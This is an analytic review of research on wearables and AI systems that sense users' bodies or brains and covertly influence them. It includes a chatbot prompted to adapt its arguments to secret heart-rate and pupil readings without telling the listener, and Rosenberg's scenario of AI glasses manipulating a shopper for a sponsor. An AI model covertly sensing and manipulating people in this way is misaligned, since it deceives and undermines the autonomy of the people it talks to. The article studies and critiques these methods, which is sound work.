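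Zhao and colleagues then tried the method on alcohol craving. They divided 26 risky drinkers into a group that wore an Apple Watch that tapped and a group that received no intervention. The taps were 30 per cent slower than the wearer's pulse, so a pulse of 90 produced 63 taps a minute, and if the pulse fell to 72, the taps slowed to 50. Because the taps were always slower than the pulse, the design could keep lowering the heart rate, and the researchers set a minimum of 40 taps a minute. They told participants that the taps helped the watch collect its signal, and explained the true purpose afterwards.

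Craving rose less in the group that felt the taps, during exposure to alcohol and afterwards, but anxiety didn't change. Heart-rate variability also rose less, which the team counted as a success because alcohol cues increase it in heavy drinkers. A product that used rising variability as a sign of calm would have classified the craving as relaxation.

The control group felt no taps, so the benefit could have come from any distraction on the wrist. *Wearables in ADHD* describes a trial in which 49 young adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder wore Doppel, a vibrating wristband, for eight weeks. Some received vibrations linked to their heart rate and others received fixed patterns. Anxiety and focus improved in both groups, with no significant difference between them, so linking the vibrations to heart rate appears to have added no benefit.

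### Is the deception worth it?

A slow beat can calm people. In an earlier experiment with the Doppel wristband, Azevedo, Bennett and colleagues (2017, *The calming effect of a new wearable device*) told two groups waiting to give a public speech that the wristband was measuring their blood pressure. The group whose wristband vibrated with a slow beat reported less anxiety and showed a smaller rise in skin conductance than the group whose wristband was off. The method's main attraction over an app that requires attention is that a person who is already struggling doesn't have to do anything.

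But false heartbeat feedback can frighten people at least as effectively as it calms them. *The influence of false interoceptive feedback on emotional state and balance responses* tested 60 young adults at the edge of a raised platform. Feedback of a falsely fast heartbeat made them feel more fearful and less steady, while a falsely slow one had no significant effect compared with no feedback. With 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a small calming effect. Still, a faulty setting might harm users more than a correct one helps them.

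Akhtar (2026), in *Reflective Computing*, scored 134 interactive systems on whether they keep people's inner states private and free from covert influence. EmotionCheck was one of 13 that got the lowest score, because of its false feedback. The score seems fair for a product but too severe for an experiment. As with the MIT tutor, the secrecy was meant to rule out the effect of expectation, and Zhao's team had ethical approval and debriefed everyone. A company selling the device would not have that reason for secrecy.

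The lie may not be necessary either, since anxiety fell even when participants knew the beat might be false, though they still didn't know its purpose. Doppel lets users choose a slower vibration to calm down or a faster one to feel alert, so they consent to the same sensation. An accurate alert can also help if the person can act on it. *Examining the effect of a wearable, anxiety detection technology*, a pilot trial, found that autistic children who used an anxiety meter were more likely to start calming strategies during stressful tasks, and their heart rates rose less.

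EmotionCheck had been tested only in a laboratory when The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Researchers Create Mental Health Personal Aid* (2018) reported plans to try the technology on an Apple Watch during classes and exams. In the longer term, Costa hoped that a device might predict when and where people would become anxious and calm them before they noticed, which would give them less control. Anxiety before an exam is sometimes a sign that a student should revise, and calming the student too early could remove that prompt.

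## Two experiments whose participants did not know what the loop was doing

In two experiments published in 2016, participants could see the loop's output on a screen but did not know how their brain activity affected it. In the first, a computer learned from people's brain responses where they wanted a cursor to go. In the second, researchers rewarded people for producing brain patterns associated with liking or disliking, which slightly changed how much they liked certain faces.

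### A cursor that learned from the person watching it

Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016), in *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity*, recorded EEG from 64 electrodes while 19 people watched a cursor on a four-by-four grid of points, with one corner as the target. Every three seconds the cursor jumped to a neighbouring point, and participants pressed one key if the jump was acceptable as a way of reaching the target and another if it wasn't. The computer logged the key presses but did not use them to steer the cursor.

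For the first 600 jumps, about half an hour, the cursor moved at random. The team used these recordings to train a classifier for each person to distinguish jumps straight toward the target from jumps at least 135 degrees off course. The classifier took the average voltage at each of the 64 electrodes in eight 50-millisecond slices, starting 50 milliseconds after the jump. It multiplied each of these 512 averages by a learned weight and added up the results. It then labeled the jump "correct" or "incorrect" depending on which side of a threshold the total fell.

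The classifier relied mostly on activity from the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the middle of the forehead. Zander and colleagues think this activity reflects the brain comparing what happened with what it expected. The response also varied steadily with the angle of the jump, though the classifier was trained only on the smallest and largest angles.

Sixteen people then took part in the live test. The cursor's direction was still random, but the software made a direction more likely after a "correct" verdict and less likely after an "incorrect" one. This is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to repeat actions that were rewarded. Here the reward was the classifier's verdict on the watcher's brain response.

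Suppose, for example, that all eight directions start with a weight of 1, so each has a probability of 12.5 per cent. If the cursor jumps south-west and the verdict is "correct", the software doubles the weight for south-west, raising its probability to 2/9, or 22 per cent. If the next jump goes north and the verdict is "incorrect", the software halves the weight for north, which cuts its probability to 6 per cent and raises that of south-west to 24 per cent.

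The rule can tolerate a poor classifier because it accumulates classifications. In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt the training task with slightly harder categories. Their classifiers correctly classified 67 per cent of jumps for one person and 64 per cent for another. If two-thirds of classifications are correct and the errors are independent, a majority of five is correct 79 per cent of the time.

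The table gives the median number of jumps the cursor needed to reach the target. The last column is for a simulated cursor that received perfect feedback on every jump.

| Grid | Random cursor | Cursor learning from EEG | Perfect feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 27 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 × 6 | 90 | 23 | 14 |

Using the EEG therefore closed more than 80 per cent of the gap between a random cursor and a perfectly informed one, even on the larger grid, which was new to the classifier. The medians do not show that the cursor sometimes ran out of jumps before reaching the target. This happened once each to seven people on the small grid and two on the large one.

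### Did the participants know?

Zander and colleagues state that participants were unaware that they influenced the cursor, but their main article describes no interview or questionnaire to support this. Participants had just watched the cursor wander for half an hour, and some may have noticed that it had improved. They were also pressing keys to judge every jump, so they could reasonably have concluded that their key presses were steering it.

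The key presses also complicate the claim that the system worked without explicit input. The participants sent no commands, but they were deliberately making the judgement that the classifier detected. The experiment shows that a computer can detect such a judgement from EEG, but not that it would detect a preference in someone paying little attention to the cursor. In this task, the key presses would probably have steered the cursor at least as well as the EEG did.

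Zander and colleagues think the brain signal's advantage lies in tasks where stating a preference takes more effort than pressing a key. They imagine an electronic book that changes its later pages according to how the reader feels about the story so far. The reader "would not even need to be aware of the system's existence".

They also point out that each jump works as a question, because it provokes a response that gives the computer information. A more advanced system could choose its questions to get the information it lacked. They warn that such a system can have goals that conflict with the user's, and that relying on automatic responses endangers informed consent. They recommend that users always have full information about the system's goals and actions.

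### An image generator that tries again

Developers already train large language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate the model's replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Rating takes effort and happens afterwards. Mihić Zidar and colleagues suggest that brain responses could supply additional feedback during a conversation without interrupting it.

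*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, by Zhang, Shen and colleagues (March 2026), tested a simpler version of the idea with images. Ten people wore 64-channel EEG caps and judged 130 images each. They read a request, looked at the image a generator had produced for it, and pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". They then judged the image again, and the researchers discarded trials where the two answers differed. The best classifier, a model pretrained on a large collection of EEG recordings, identified the answer 80.68 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

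Discarding inconsistent answers probably makes the task easier than real use, because it removes the images people were unsure about. The classifier also uses EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press. Zhang and colleagues hope to help people who can't speak or move, but that window can't be timed this way for someone who can't press a button.

In the closed loop, the person looks at an image while the classifier uses their EEG to estimate the probability that they are satisfied. At 0.5 or above, the system keeps the image. Below that, a second AI model compares the image with the original request and rewrites the instructions to fix any defects, and the generator makes another image, up to five times. Neither the classifier nor the second model learns anything permanent from the person.

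Five people judged the results from seven generators, four of which appear below.

| Generator | Satisfied with first image | Satisfied after the loop | Average rating before and after (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 28% | 2.56, 3.08 |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39% | 80% | 3.31, 4.01 |
| GPT-4o Image | 65% | 92% | 3.67, 4.16 |
| Doubao-seedream-4-0 | 58% | 95% | 4.13, 4.23 |

The improvements are large, but the experiment compares the loop's results only with the first image. An AI model that checks an image against the request and corrects the mistakes should improve it without any EEG. Five rounds of correction would probably produce a steady rise anyway, although Zhang and colleagues argue that the rise they found shows that the brain signal was guiding the process. A yoked control would help show how much the EEG contributed.

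Some of the success rates are also hard to reconcile with the classifier's accuracy. With Doubao-seedream-4-0, 42 of every 100 first images were unsatisfactory. A classifier that accepts one bad image in five would keep about eight of them, so satisfaction could not exceed 92 per cent, yet the reported figure is 95. The classifier may have rejected bad images more often than its overall accuracy suggests. An appendix also gives a success rate of about 70 to 75 per cent for the strongest generators, which matches neither the "before" nor the "after" column.

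### Losing the signal in conversation

Zander's group has also tried to move its methods from a grid to speech. The pilot study by Mihić Zidar and colleagues included only four men, two for each mental state. Some of Zander's co-workers on the project are affiliated with the company Auryal.

To estimate workload, the team trained a classifier to distinguish mental subtraction from relaxation. It was 67.8 per cent accurate for one man and 81.0 per cent for the other, both above the 54.1 per cent threshold for beating chance. The men then competed in a spoken spelling contest run by an AI agent, with ten words ranging from "book" to "antidisestablishmentarianism". The first man's estimated workload rose significantly over the ten rounds. The second man's peaked around round seven and then fell, perhaps because he gave up on the hardest words.

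The words got harder as the session went on, so the rise could partly reflect tiredness or the longer stretches of talking. The agent also gave deliberately wrong verdicts in rounds four and seven, and the second man's peak came in round seven.

To measure agreement, the team used the classifiers trained on the cursor task. An AI agent read out sentences whose last word was expected, less expected or odd, as in "While eating the soup, Ariel could taste the mold." If the cursor response reflects a general sense that something is wrong, the odd endings should trigger it. The classifiers' output fluctuated throughout the conversation and showed no clear response to the last words, so the team did not test it statistically.

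Mihić Zidar and colleagues offer two explanations. The classifier was trained on the half-second or so of brain activity after a sudden jump, but a conversation has no equally clear moment to apply it. An unexpected word may also produce a different brain response from a cursor going the wrong way. Either would be a serious obstacle to using this signal as a reward for a chatbot, because a program trained on these fluctuations would mostly learn from noise.

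### Rewarding a brain pattern that people cannot identify

In the second experiment, the person did the learning instead. It used decoded neurofeedback, which rewards people for producing a chosen pattern of brain activity without telling them what the pattern is. The recordings came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen throughout the brain in small cubes called voxels.

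*Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region Led to Opposite Emotional States* (Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues, 2016) examines whether one brain region can produce both liking and disliking. Thirty people took part in the main experiment at a research institute in Kyoto. They first rated 400 photographs of faces from 1 (least liked) to 10 (most liked). For each person, the researchers picked 15 neutrally rated faces for training and another 15 for comparison.

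On another day, 24 of them rated 240 of the faces again inside the scanner. The team used these recordings to build a decoder for each person, which estimated a rating from activity in the cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the brain's two halves:

estimated rating = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Each a is the activity of one voxel, each w is the weight the decoder learned for it, and b is the person's average rating. The decoder used about 220 voxels per person.

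Training took three days. On each attempt, a neutral face appeared for half a second. Participants then had six seconds to "somehow regulate" their brain activity and so make a green disk as large as possible. The disk appeared after a pause, and bigger disks earned more money, up to 3,000 yen a day. Participants made about 160 attempts a day, so each face appeared about 32 times over the three days.

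For 12 people, the size of the disk followed the estimated rating, and for another 12 it followed 11 minus that rating. If the decoder's estimate was 7, the first group saw a disk of size 7 and the second saw one of size 4. Both groups had the same instructions, but the first earned money for brain patterns associated with liking and the second for patterns associated with disliking.

Afterwards, the first group rated the training faces about 0.6 points higher than before, according to Brown University's *With MRI technique, brain scientists induce feelings about faces* (2016). The second group's ratings of them fell by a slightly smaller amount. Neither group significantly changed its ratings of the 15 comparison faces. Six other people saw the same faces without neurofeedback, and their ratings didn't change significantly either.

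This design rules out more alternative explanations than most of the experiments on games and headbands do. Both groups expected to improve, tried hard, saw the faces repeatedly and earned money, so none of these factors easily explains why their ratings moved in opposite directions. The bonuses did not differ significantly between the groups.

The people whose brain activity shifted most also tended to change their ratings most (a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match). Part of that correlation came from the difference between the two groups, and it fell to 0.57 after the team removed that difference.

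Shibata and colleagues report no ratings later than 20 minutes after the last training session, so it is unknown how long the effect lasted. They also trained the two directions in different people, as Cortese, Lau and Kawato (2017) note, so the experiment cannot show whether more training could undo the change.

Unlike Zander's team, Shibata and colleagues describe how they checked awareness. They interviewed the 24 trained participants right after the final ratings, and nobody's answers showed that they understood what controlled the disk. The researchers then explained the method and asked participants to guess their group, and the guesses were no better than chance. With 12 people in a group, however, this test is fairly insensitive, because even nine correct guesses out of 12 would not have differed significantly from chance.

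### How well the result holds up

*Toward a comprehensive understanding of the neural mechanisms of decoded neurofeedback*, a review by Shibata, Lisi and colleagues (2019), reports effects on vision, colour perception, confidence and fear as well as on faces. Only two of 90 participants said they had occasionally used a strategy related to the target. In one of the fear experiments, neither participants nor experimenters knew who was receiving which training. These findings replicate the general method, but they don't test whether the change in liking for faces would recur.

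Cushing, Lau and colleagues later tested the method on people diagnosed with phobias of at least two kinds of animal, in *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias* (2024). A computer chose one phobia to treat and another as a control. Participants tried to enlarge a disk, which grew when activity in a visual area of the brain resembled the pattern for the target animal. They did not have to see the animal during training, and the decoder came from brain recordings of 22 people without the phobia. The team planned to include 30 people but had to stop early during the pandemic, leaving 18 for the main analysis.

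The response of the amygdala, a brain structure involved in reacting to threats, fell by 0.60 units for the treated phobia and 0.43 for the control phobia, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.033). But the response to the treated phobia had started slightly higher and the two ended almost level, so some of the difference may be due to chance variation in the starting values. People's ratings of their fear did not change. Cushing and colleagues had predicted this before the trial, based on an earlier study, and suggest that the training might make ordinary exposure therapy easier. Skin conductance could not show whether fear had fallen, because the feared animals had produced no measurable response even before treatment.

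Participants could not guess which animal was the target, and their common strategies included thinking about family, focusing on the breath and imagining a rollercoaster ride. The trial supports the claim that people can learn to produce a pattern without knowing what it represents, but it is weaker evidence that doing so changes how they feel. It had no follow-up visit, so it doesn't show how long the effects last.

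Kvamme (2022), in *Can neurofeedback provide evidence of direct brain behavior causality*, raises a more basic objection. A good control group can show that the training changed both brain activity and behaviour, but not that the change in the targeted activity caused the change in behaviour, because the training could have affected each separately. Kvamme gives a claim from an earlier vision experiment by Shibata's group as an example.

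In their review, Shibata and colleagues reply to several related objections. Changes in breathing, for example, would raise or lower the fMRI signal across the brain, so they are unlikely to produce a fine local pattern. The signal outside the target region also contained little information about the trained pattern, though they concede that failing to detect information there doesn't prove there was none. Much of the defence comes from the method's developers. Mitsuo Kawato, who co-authored the face experiment, the review and the phobia trial, is an inventor on patents related to the method.

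Kvamme's objection matters a great deal to neuroscientists studying what the cingulate cortex does, but much less to people worried about manipulation. If the training reliably changes what people like, it influences them whichever part of the brain is responsible. The greater doubt is whether it does so reliably. Olza, Santana and Soto (2025) say in *DecNefLab* that progress is limited by how much learning varies between people and by reliance on indirect measures of learning.

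### Who adapts to whom

Both loops use reinforcement learning, but the software is the learner in one and the person is the learner in the other. In the cursor experiment, the software adapts to the person, using their brain response as its reward. The face experiment rewards the person with the software's disk and with money, and their brain activity changes to suit a target the researchers chose. In line with this account, Shibata and colleagues' review of pooled scans from 73 participants found that activity in the brain's reward regions rose with the size of the disk.

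The cursor experiment therefore mainly shows that a computer can infer a preference that someone has not communicated to it. It doesn't show that the computer can change the preference. A system with more freedom, if rewarded for signs of approval, might learn to change what its user approves of. The cursor could not do this because the target stayed in its corner throughout each grid.

The same method would be difficult to use secretly outside a laboratory because it needed a cap with 64 electrodes, half an hour of calibration, and a user attending to a single object whose movements the computer timed exactly. The agreement classifier failed in conversation, which suggests that better headsets alone wouldn't be enough.

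The face experiment is direct evidence that people can be influenced without recognising it, but the effect was small and the conditions were even less practical. An MRI scanner can't be hidden, and the participants cooperated fully, lying still and trying for three days to enlarge a disk for money. Neither experiment tried to change anyone's mind about a real issue, as a chatbot might by adjusting its arguments to signals from its listener's body.

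The researchers on the face study knew that people could misuse the technique. Brown University reports that they mentioned "a kind of brainwashing" and thought it might be good if the effect proved somewhat limited. Participants gave written consent to the experiment without knowing that it aimed to change their preferences. Even after learning how the method worked, they couldn't tell whether it had made them like the faces more or less. If a commercial system had a similar effect, its users probably couldn't report it either.

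## A chatbot that argued better while secretly sensing its listener

Chatbots can change people's minds with words alone. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested whether a chatbot argues more persuasively when it receives its listener's heart rate and pupil size. Each of 24 people had four spoken conversations in virtual reality with a chatbot that opposed their opinions. While the sensing was secret, participants found the chatbot more persuasive when it had their signals. Across all four conversations, their opinions also moved further toward the chatbot's side when it had the signals. But the experiment was small, and the chatbot with sensing also had extra instructions, which may explain some or all of the difference.

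### Four arguments in a headset

Participants wore a virtual-reality headset with a heart-rate sensor in the visor and cameras that measured their pupils. They wore it throughout, so nothing visible changed when the software started or stopped passing the readings to the chatbot.

Participants first rated their agreement with 20 statements about AI ethics, education, the cost of living and social media, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person then picked four on which they held a clear position. For each one, they stated their view aloud and GPT-4 Turbo, which also ran the MIT tutor, took the opposite side in replies of no more than two sentences. Each conversation lasted six to eight minutes. Participants had 50 seconds to answer each message, and a flashing red light marked the limit. Afterwards they rated the statement again and scored how persuasive the chatbot was, also from 1 to 7.

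In two of the four conversations, the model received figures on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message, along with their resting averages. The researchers prompted it to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt without mentioning the signals. The MIT tutor's prompt similarly kept engagement scores from the learner. In the other two conversations, the researchers removed the heart and pupil data and the instructions about them.

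Participants first had one conversation with sensing and one without, and were told nothing about the sensing. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupils, and they had another conversation of each kind, so the announcement was false for one of those two conversations. An ethics committee had approved the deception, and the team debriefed everyone at the end. Participants knew all along that the chatbot was arguing against them, so only the sensing was secret.

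### More persuasive, according to the listeners

Before the announcement, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at an average of 3.75 with sensing and 2.33 without. The difference of 1.42 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17) barely changed when the team adjusted for which conversation came first. Even the higher score was just below the middle of the scale.

For opinions, the team counted 93 conversations, leaving out three in which the person had started from a neutral position.

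| Result | With sensing | Without sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion moved toward the chatbot | 25 of 47 | 12 of 46 |
| Opinion did not change | 16 of 47 | 28 of 46 |
| Opinion moved away from the chatbot | 6 of 47 | 6 of 46 |
| Replies containing a question mark | 67.9% | 91.9% |

On average, opinions moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position when it used sensing (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). This figure pools all four conversations, so about half the data come from people who had been told about the sensing. Wei and colleagues found no clear difference in the gain before and after the announcement, but with only 24 people they could easily have missed one. The evidence that secrecy matters therefore comes from the persuasiveness ratings.

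Those ratings are an imperfect guide to persuasion. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people think a message is and their attitudes. One of Wei's participants said "It didn't change my mind", but thought the chatbot's points were quite valid.

### Data, instructions or fewer questions?

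The sensing version had both the body data and the instructions to use them, so the main experiment can't show which one mattered. A pilot test provides some evidence. Five people supplied 63 remarks, each with an elevated heart rate and a report of the emotion they had felt. The model replied to every remark in four set-ups. Four researchers who didn't know which set-up had produced each reply judged whether it adapted to the speaker's emotion, giving 252 judgements per set-up.

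| | Body data in the prompt | No body data |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to use the signals | 251 of 252 | 38 of 252 |
| No such instructions | 7 of 252 | 18 of 252 |

The model adapted visibly only when it had both, which is evidence against the idea that the instructions alone explain the result. But the judges were looking for emotional adaptation. Telling a model to choose a tone could also change its replies in other ways, and those changes might be what persuaded people.

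The pilot also doesn't show that the model needed the listener's real data. The model might have adapted just as visibly to somebody else's readings or to invented ones. The main experiment had no yoked control, and it left out the instructions-only version that the team had already built for the pilot.

The readings may have given the model little useful information. For each turn it received the standard deviation, which measures how much a signal varied but not whether the heart sped up or slowed down. It had the person's resting average but not their current one, so it could not tell from these figures whether the heart was beating faster than usual. The measuring period also included the spoken reply, which could alter heart rate through breathing, and a flashing light on the display could alter pupil size. Wei and colleagues describe the signals as ambiguous and do not claim that the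 model recognised emotions.

A more mundane explanation is that the sensing version asked fewer questions. About two-thirds of its replies contained a question mark, compared with nearly all replies without sensing. Its conversations were also shorter by 0.77 turns out of roughly six and a half, though its replies were about the same length. An opponent that answers almost everything with another question may be tiring, especially under a time limit, and uses fewer of the two sentences in each reply to make a case.

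Larger experiments give this explanation some support. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to chatbots about political issues. Chatbots prompted to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.34 for those prompted simply to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, which relies heavily on asking people about their own experiences, shifted opinions less than the simple prompt did. However, psychologists have often found that rhetorical questions make a message more persuasive, and the sensing version still asked many of them.

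Both explanations could be true. Perhaps a jumpy pulse led the model to assert more and ask fewer questions. In that case the sensor did cause the change in style, but a designer who noticed the pattern could get much the same benefit without a sensor by writing "ask fewer questions" into the prompt. A chatbot with that instruction and no body data would have been a useful fifth condition in the pilot and a better comparison in the main experiment.

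### How much does tailoring usually add?

Sensing is a form of personalisation, and the best-known evidence that personalisation helps a chatbot persuade has recently weakened. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that people would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than with a human debater.

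The article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The estimated advantage in odds is still large, at 49 per cent, but is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07).

Other experiments have mostly found little or nothing:

- Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages to suit each reader's demographic and political traits. These moved opinions by 4.83 points, against 6.20 for one generic message, a difference that was not significant.
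- Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.
- In the 76,977-person study, personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one, even though some of the chatbots had the person's own written reasons for their view.
- Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people about a flood-defence budget for a fictional city. The most persuasive assistant was neutral in tone and did not relate its arguments to the listener's job or hobbies.

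Wei's result is very large by this standard. A shift of 0.57 on a 1-to-7 scale covers 9.5 per cent of its range, about 20 times what personalisation added in the big British study and more than the whole effect of talking to a chatbot with the simple prompt there. The comparison is rough because the scales and topics differ. The true gain is probably near the lower end of the confidence interval, which runs from 1 to 18 per cent of the scale, because small experiments that reach significance tend to overstate the effect.

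Wei and colleagues can reasonably reply that a person's pulse changes during an argument, while their age doesn't. A signal that follows each exchange could be useful even if a demographic profile isn't, and studies of fixed traits can't rule this out. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, themselves expect other experiments to find advantages to personalisation. But a chatbot already receives any objections the listener states, so body data would have to add something to the words.

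A chatbot that misreads its listener, for example by mistaking concentration for anger, could also become less persuasive. In the GPT-4 message experiment, messages written for traits the reader didn't have moved opinions by 3.12 points, half as much as the generic message. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), falsely personalised donation appeals raised less than generic ones in both studies, while correctly personalised appeals did better than generic ones in only one.

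All of these people read or argued because a researcher asked them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot to use in ordinary life. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Despite more than 92,000 chat sessions, 40 per cent of that group never had a conversation in which the subject came up.

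The quiet campaign had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations after eight weeks. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. Wei's experiment resembles the second case, since its participants had agreed to take part in an argument. Sensing might strengthen an argument already under way, but most people don't regularly debate chatbots.

Wei and colleagues also measured opinions only at the end of each conversation. In the British study, 36 to 42 per cent of one chatbot's effect remained a month later. A changed opinion may not lead to a changed decision, either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that chatbots made people much more likely to sign real petitions, but that the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that increased signing most.

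### After participants heard about the sensing

Once participants knew that the chatbot could read their bodies, the persuasiveness advantage of sensing shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which was not significant (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.78). Disclosure may have protected them, but by then they were also more tired and more used to the chatbot, because the announcement always came halfway through. Participants could not unlearn it, so the same people could not be tested in the reverse order. Telling half of them at the start and the other half at the end would have separated these explanations.

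The team checked whether ratings had drifted downward over time. Averaged across the sensing and non-sensing conditions, ratings rose from 2.84 in the first conversation to 3.24 in the second, then fell to 1.96 right after the announcement and stayed low at 2.12. Disclosure explains such a sudden fall better than tiredness does, though any interruption at that point might have had some effect.

The fall also makes the smaller advantage hard to interpret. The scale starts at 1, so when the average is near 2 there is little room for one version to score below another. Judging by the averages, ratings of the chatbot without sensing fell too, from 2.33 to about 1.9. People seem to have thought less of the chatbot whether or not it was using their signals in that conversation.

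Their opinions still moved toward the chatbot's position about as much as before. One participant knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". If that pattern is real, disclosure changed people's view of the chatbot more than it changed how much the chatbot persuaded them.

Larger experiments suggest that a disclosure's effect depends on its content. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to different disclosures before a conversation with the same persuasive chatbot. With no disclosure, opinions shifted by 12.6 points out of 100. A prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, modelled on the EU's approach, made no difference (13.1 points), probably because nearly everyone already knew. When people also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position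 it would argue for and told it to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that general warnings produced a similar reduction, of about 46 per cent, in two experiments with 3,208 people. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), Carrella, Simchon and colleagues put warning pop-ups on political advertisements that matched the reader's personality, but in three studies readers still rated those advertisements as more persuasive than untailored ones.

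Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a chatbot that steered shoppers toward sponsored e-books. It succeeded with 61.2 per cent of them. When the researchers added a warning and "Sponsored" labels, it succeeded with 55.5 per cent, which was not a significant reduction.

No simple rule fits all four, since the shoppers knew the chatbot's purpose. They may not have cared, because a sponsored book can still be a good read. But Wei's announcement most resembles the pop-ups, because it told people about a method of tailoring when they already knew the chatbot was trying to win the argument.

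### An indicator, an off switch and a log

Wei and colleagues recommend that a system continuously show when a chatbot has access to body data and make clear when it is using them to shape a reply. They also recommend that the display describe where the data go and leave out guesses about the user's feelings. Leaving out the guesses seems wise, given how readily people accept a device's label for their own emotions. But such a display is weak protection against persuasion. A notice that also named the position the chatbot was pushing would probably work better, judging by the experiment in which a notice halved the shift. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even this effect may fade as people get used to seeing the notice, and an indicator that never goes away would be especially easy to ignore.

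The off switch has more direct support. Wei and colleagues want users to be able to turn off the adaptation at any time without losing the service, and they specify that the switch must remove the instructions as well as the data. Their two versions of the chatbot differed in both, so the case for the switch doesn't depend on which one made the chatbot more persuasive.

The main weakness of a switch that turns off the sensing is that the chatbot would still try to persuade. Without sensing, it still moved opinions in 12 of 46 conversations. If the advantage came from asking fewer questions, a company could also put that style in the ordinary prompt, and the switch would then do almost nothing. People also have to know about the switch and want to use it, and the participants who knew about the sensing couldn't tell what difference it made.

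The last proposal is a log of which signals the model received, when it received them and which adaptation instructions were active. The log would help outside investigators more than users. It would also need to record the chatbot's persuasive goal, which Wei's list does not mention, and it would miss any adaptation that the model learned in training and carried out without an instruction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the accuracy of a notice about a chatbot's purpose depends on the honesty of the company that writes it, and a log would let someone check the notice.

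An auditor still can't tell from a log of inputs whether a signal changed a particular reply. To find out, the auditor would have to replay the conversation with the body data removed or swapped for another person's and compare the replies, as Wei's team did on a small scale in the pilot. Velez and colleagues also replayed real conversations, to see how often their chatbot would bring up basic income. But testing the effect of body data requires the original readings, so the log would have to store how each user's body reacted to every argument.

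## The argument that such loops could steer people

Louis Rosenberg, who built early augmented-reality systems in the 1990s, expects companies to use persuasive, body-sensing chatbots, like the one Wei and colleagues tested, on behalf of advertisers. In *The Manipulation Problem* (2023), he warned of chatbots that would talk people into buying things, believing falsehoods or giving up personal data. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026), he restated the danger in terms of control theory, with AI-powered glasses as the main example.

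### The user in place of the heated room

Rosenberg compares such a system to a thermostat controlling a house, with a person in place of the house. A paying sponsor sets the target, which he calls an "Influence Objective", such as getting the wearer to enter a certain shop and buy a certain product. Cameras, microphones and eye trackers in the wearer's glasses serve as the thermometer, perhaps along with heart-rate, skin or EEG sensors. A generative AI model serves as the thermostat by changing what the wearer sees and hears. It tries to influence the wearer, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and tries again.

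He imagines a man in a coffeehouse who is thinking of buying a car. While the man looks away, the glasses add a realistic couple at the next table. They make small talk until his gaze shows that he is listening, then start praising a car they have just bought. They talk about performance if he perks up when they mention the engine, and drop the sound system if his attention fades. He thinks he is overhearing two strangers and doesn't know that his own facial reactions are directing their conversation. The example would require sophisticated glasses, but the same loop could run through a voice in an earbud.

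A thermostat measures the temperature that the householder sets, but the glasses measure attention while the sponsor wants a sale. The loop could keep the man listening all afternoon without bringing him closer to buying the car. The argument therefore depends on three premises: the signal tracks something relevant to the decision, the agent's output can influence the decision, and somebody gives the system a goal such as a sale.

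### What a body signal reveals about a decision

The link between signal and decision has the weakest support. *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (2025) describes why arousal is hard to measure with wristbands in daily life. People wear the bands too loosely, and the body's response doesn't coincide with the moment they report stress. The researchers therefore counted a detected stress event as correct if it fell within ten minutes of the report. That may be enough for a stress diary, but in a short sales conversation a ten-minute window would cover every sentence the agent had spoken.

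*Aura* (2026) describes a prototype that reads a user's facial expression through a webcam, which avoids the problem of a loose sensor strap, and adjusts a language model's reply partway through. Its classifier sorts faces into neutral, happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, disgust and anger. It has no category for doubt or for being close to a decision, the states a salesperson would most want to detect.

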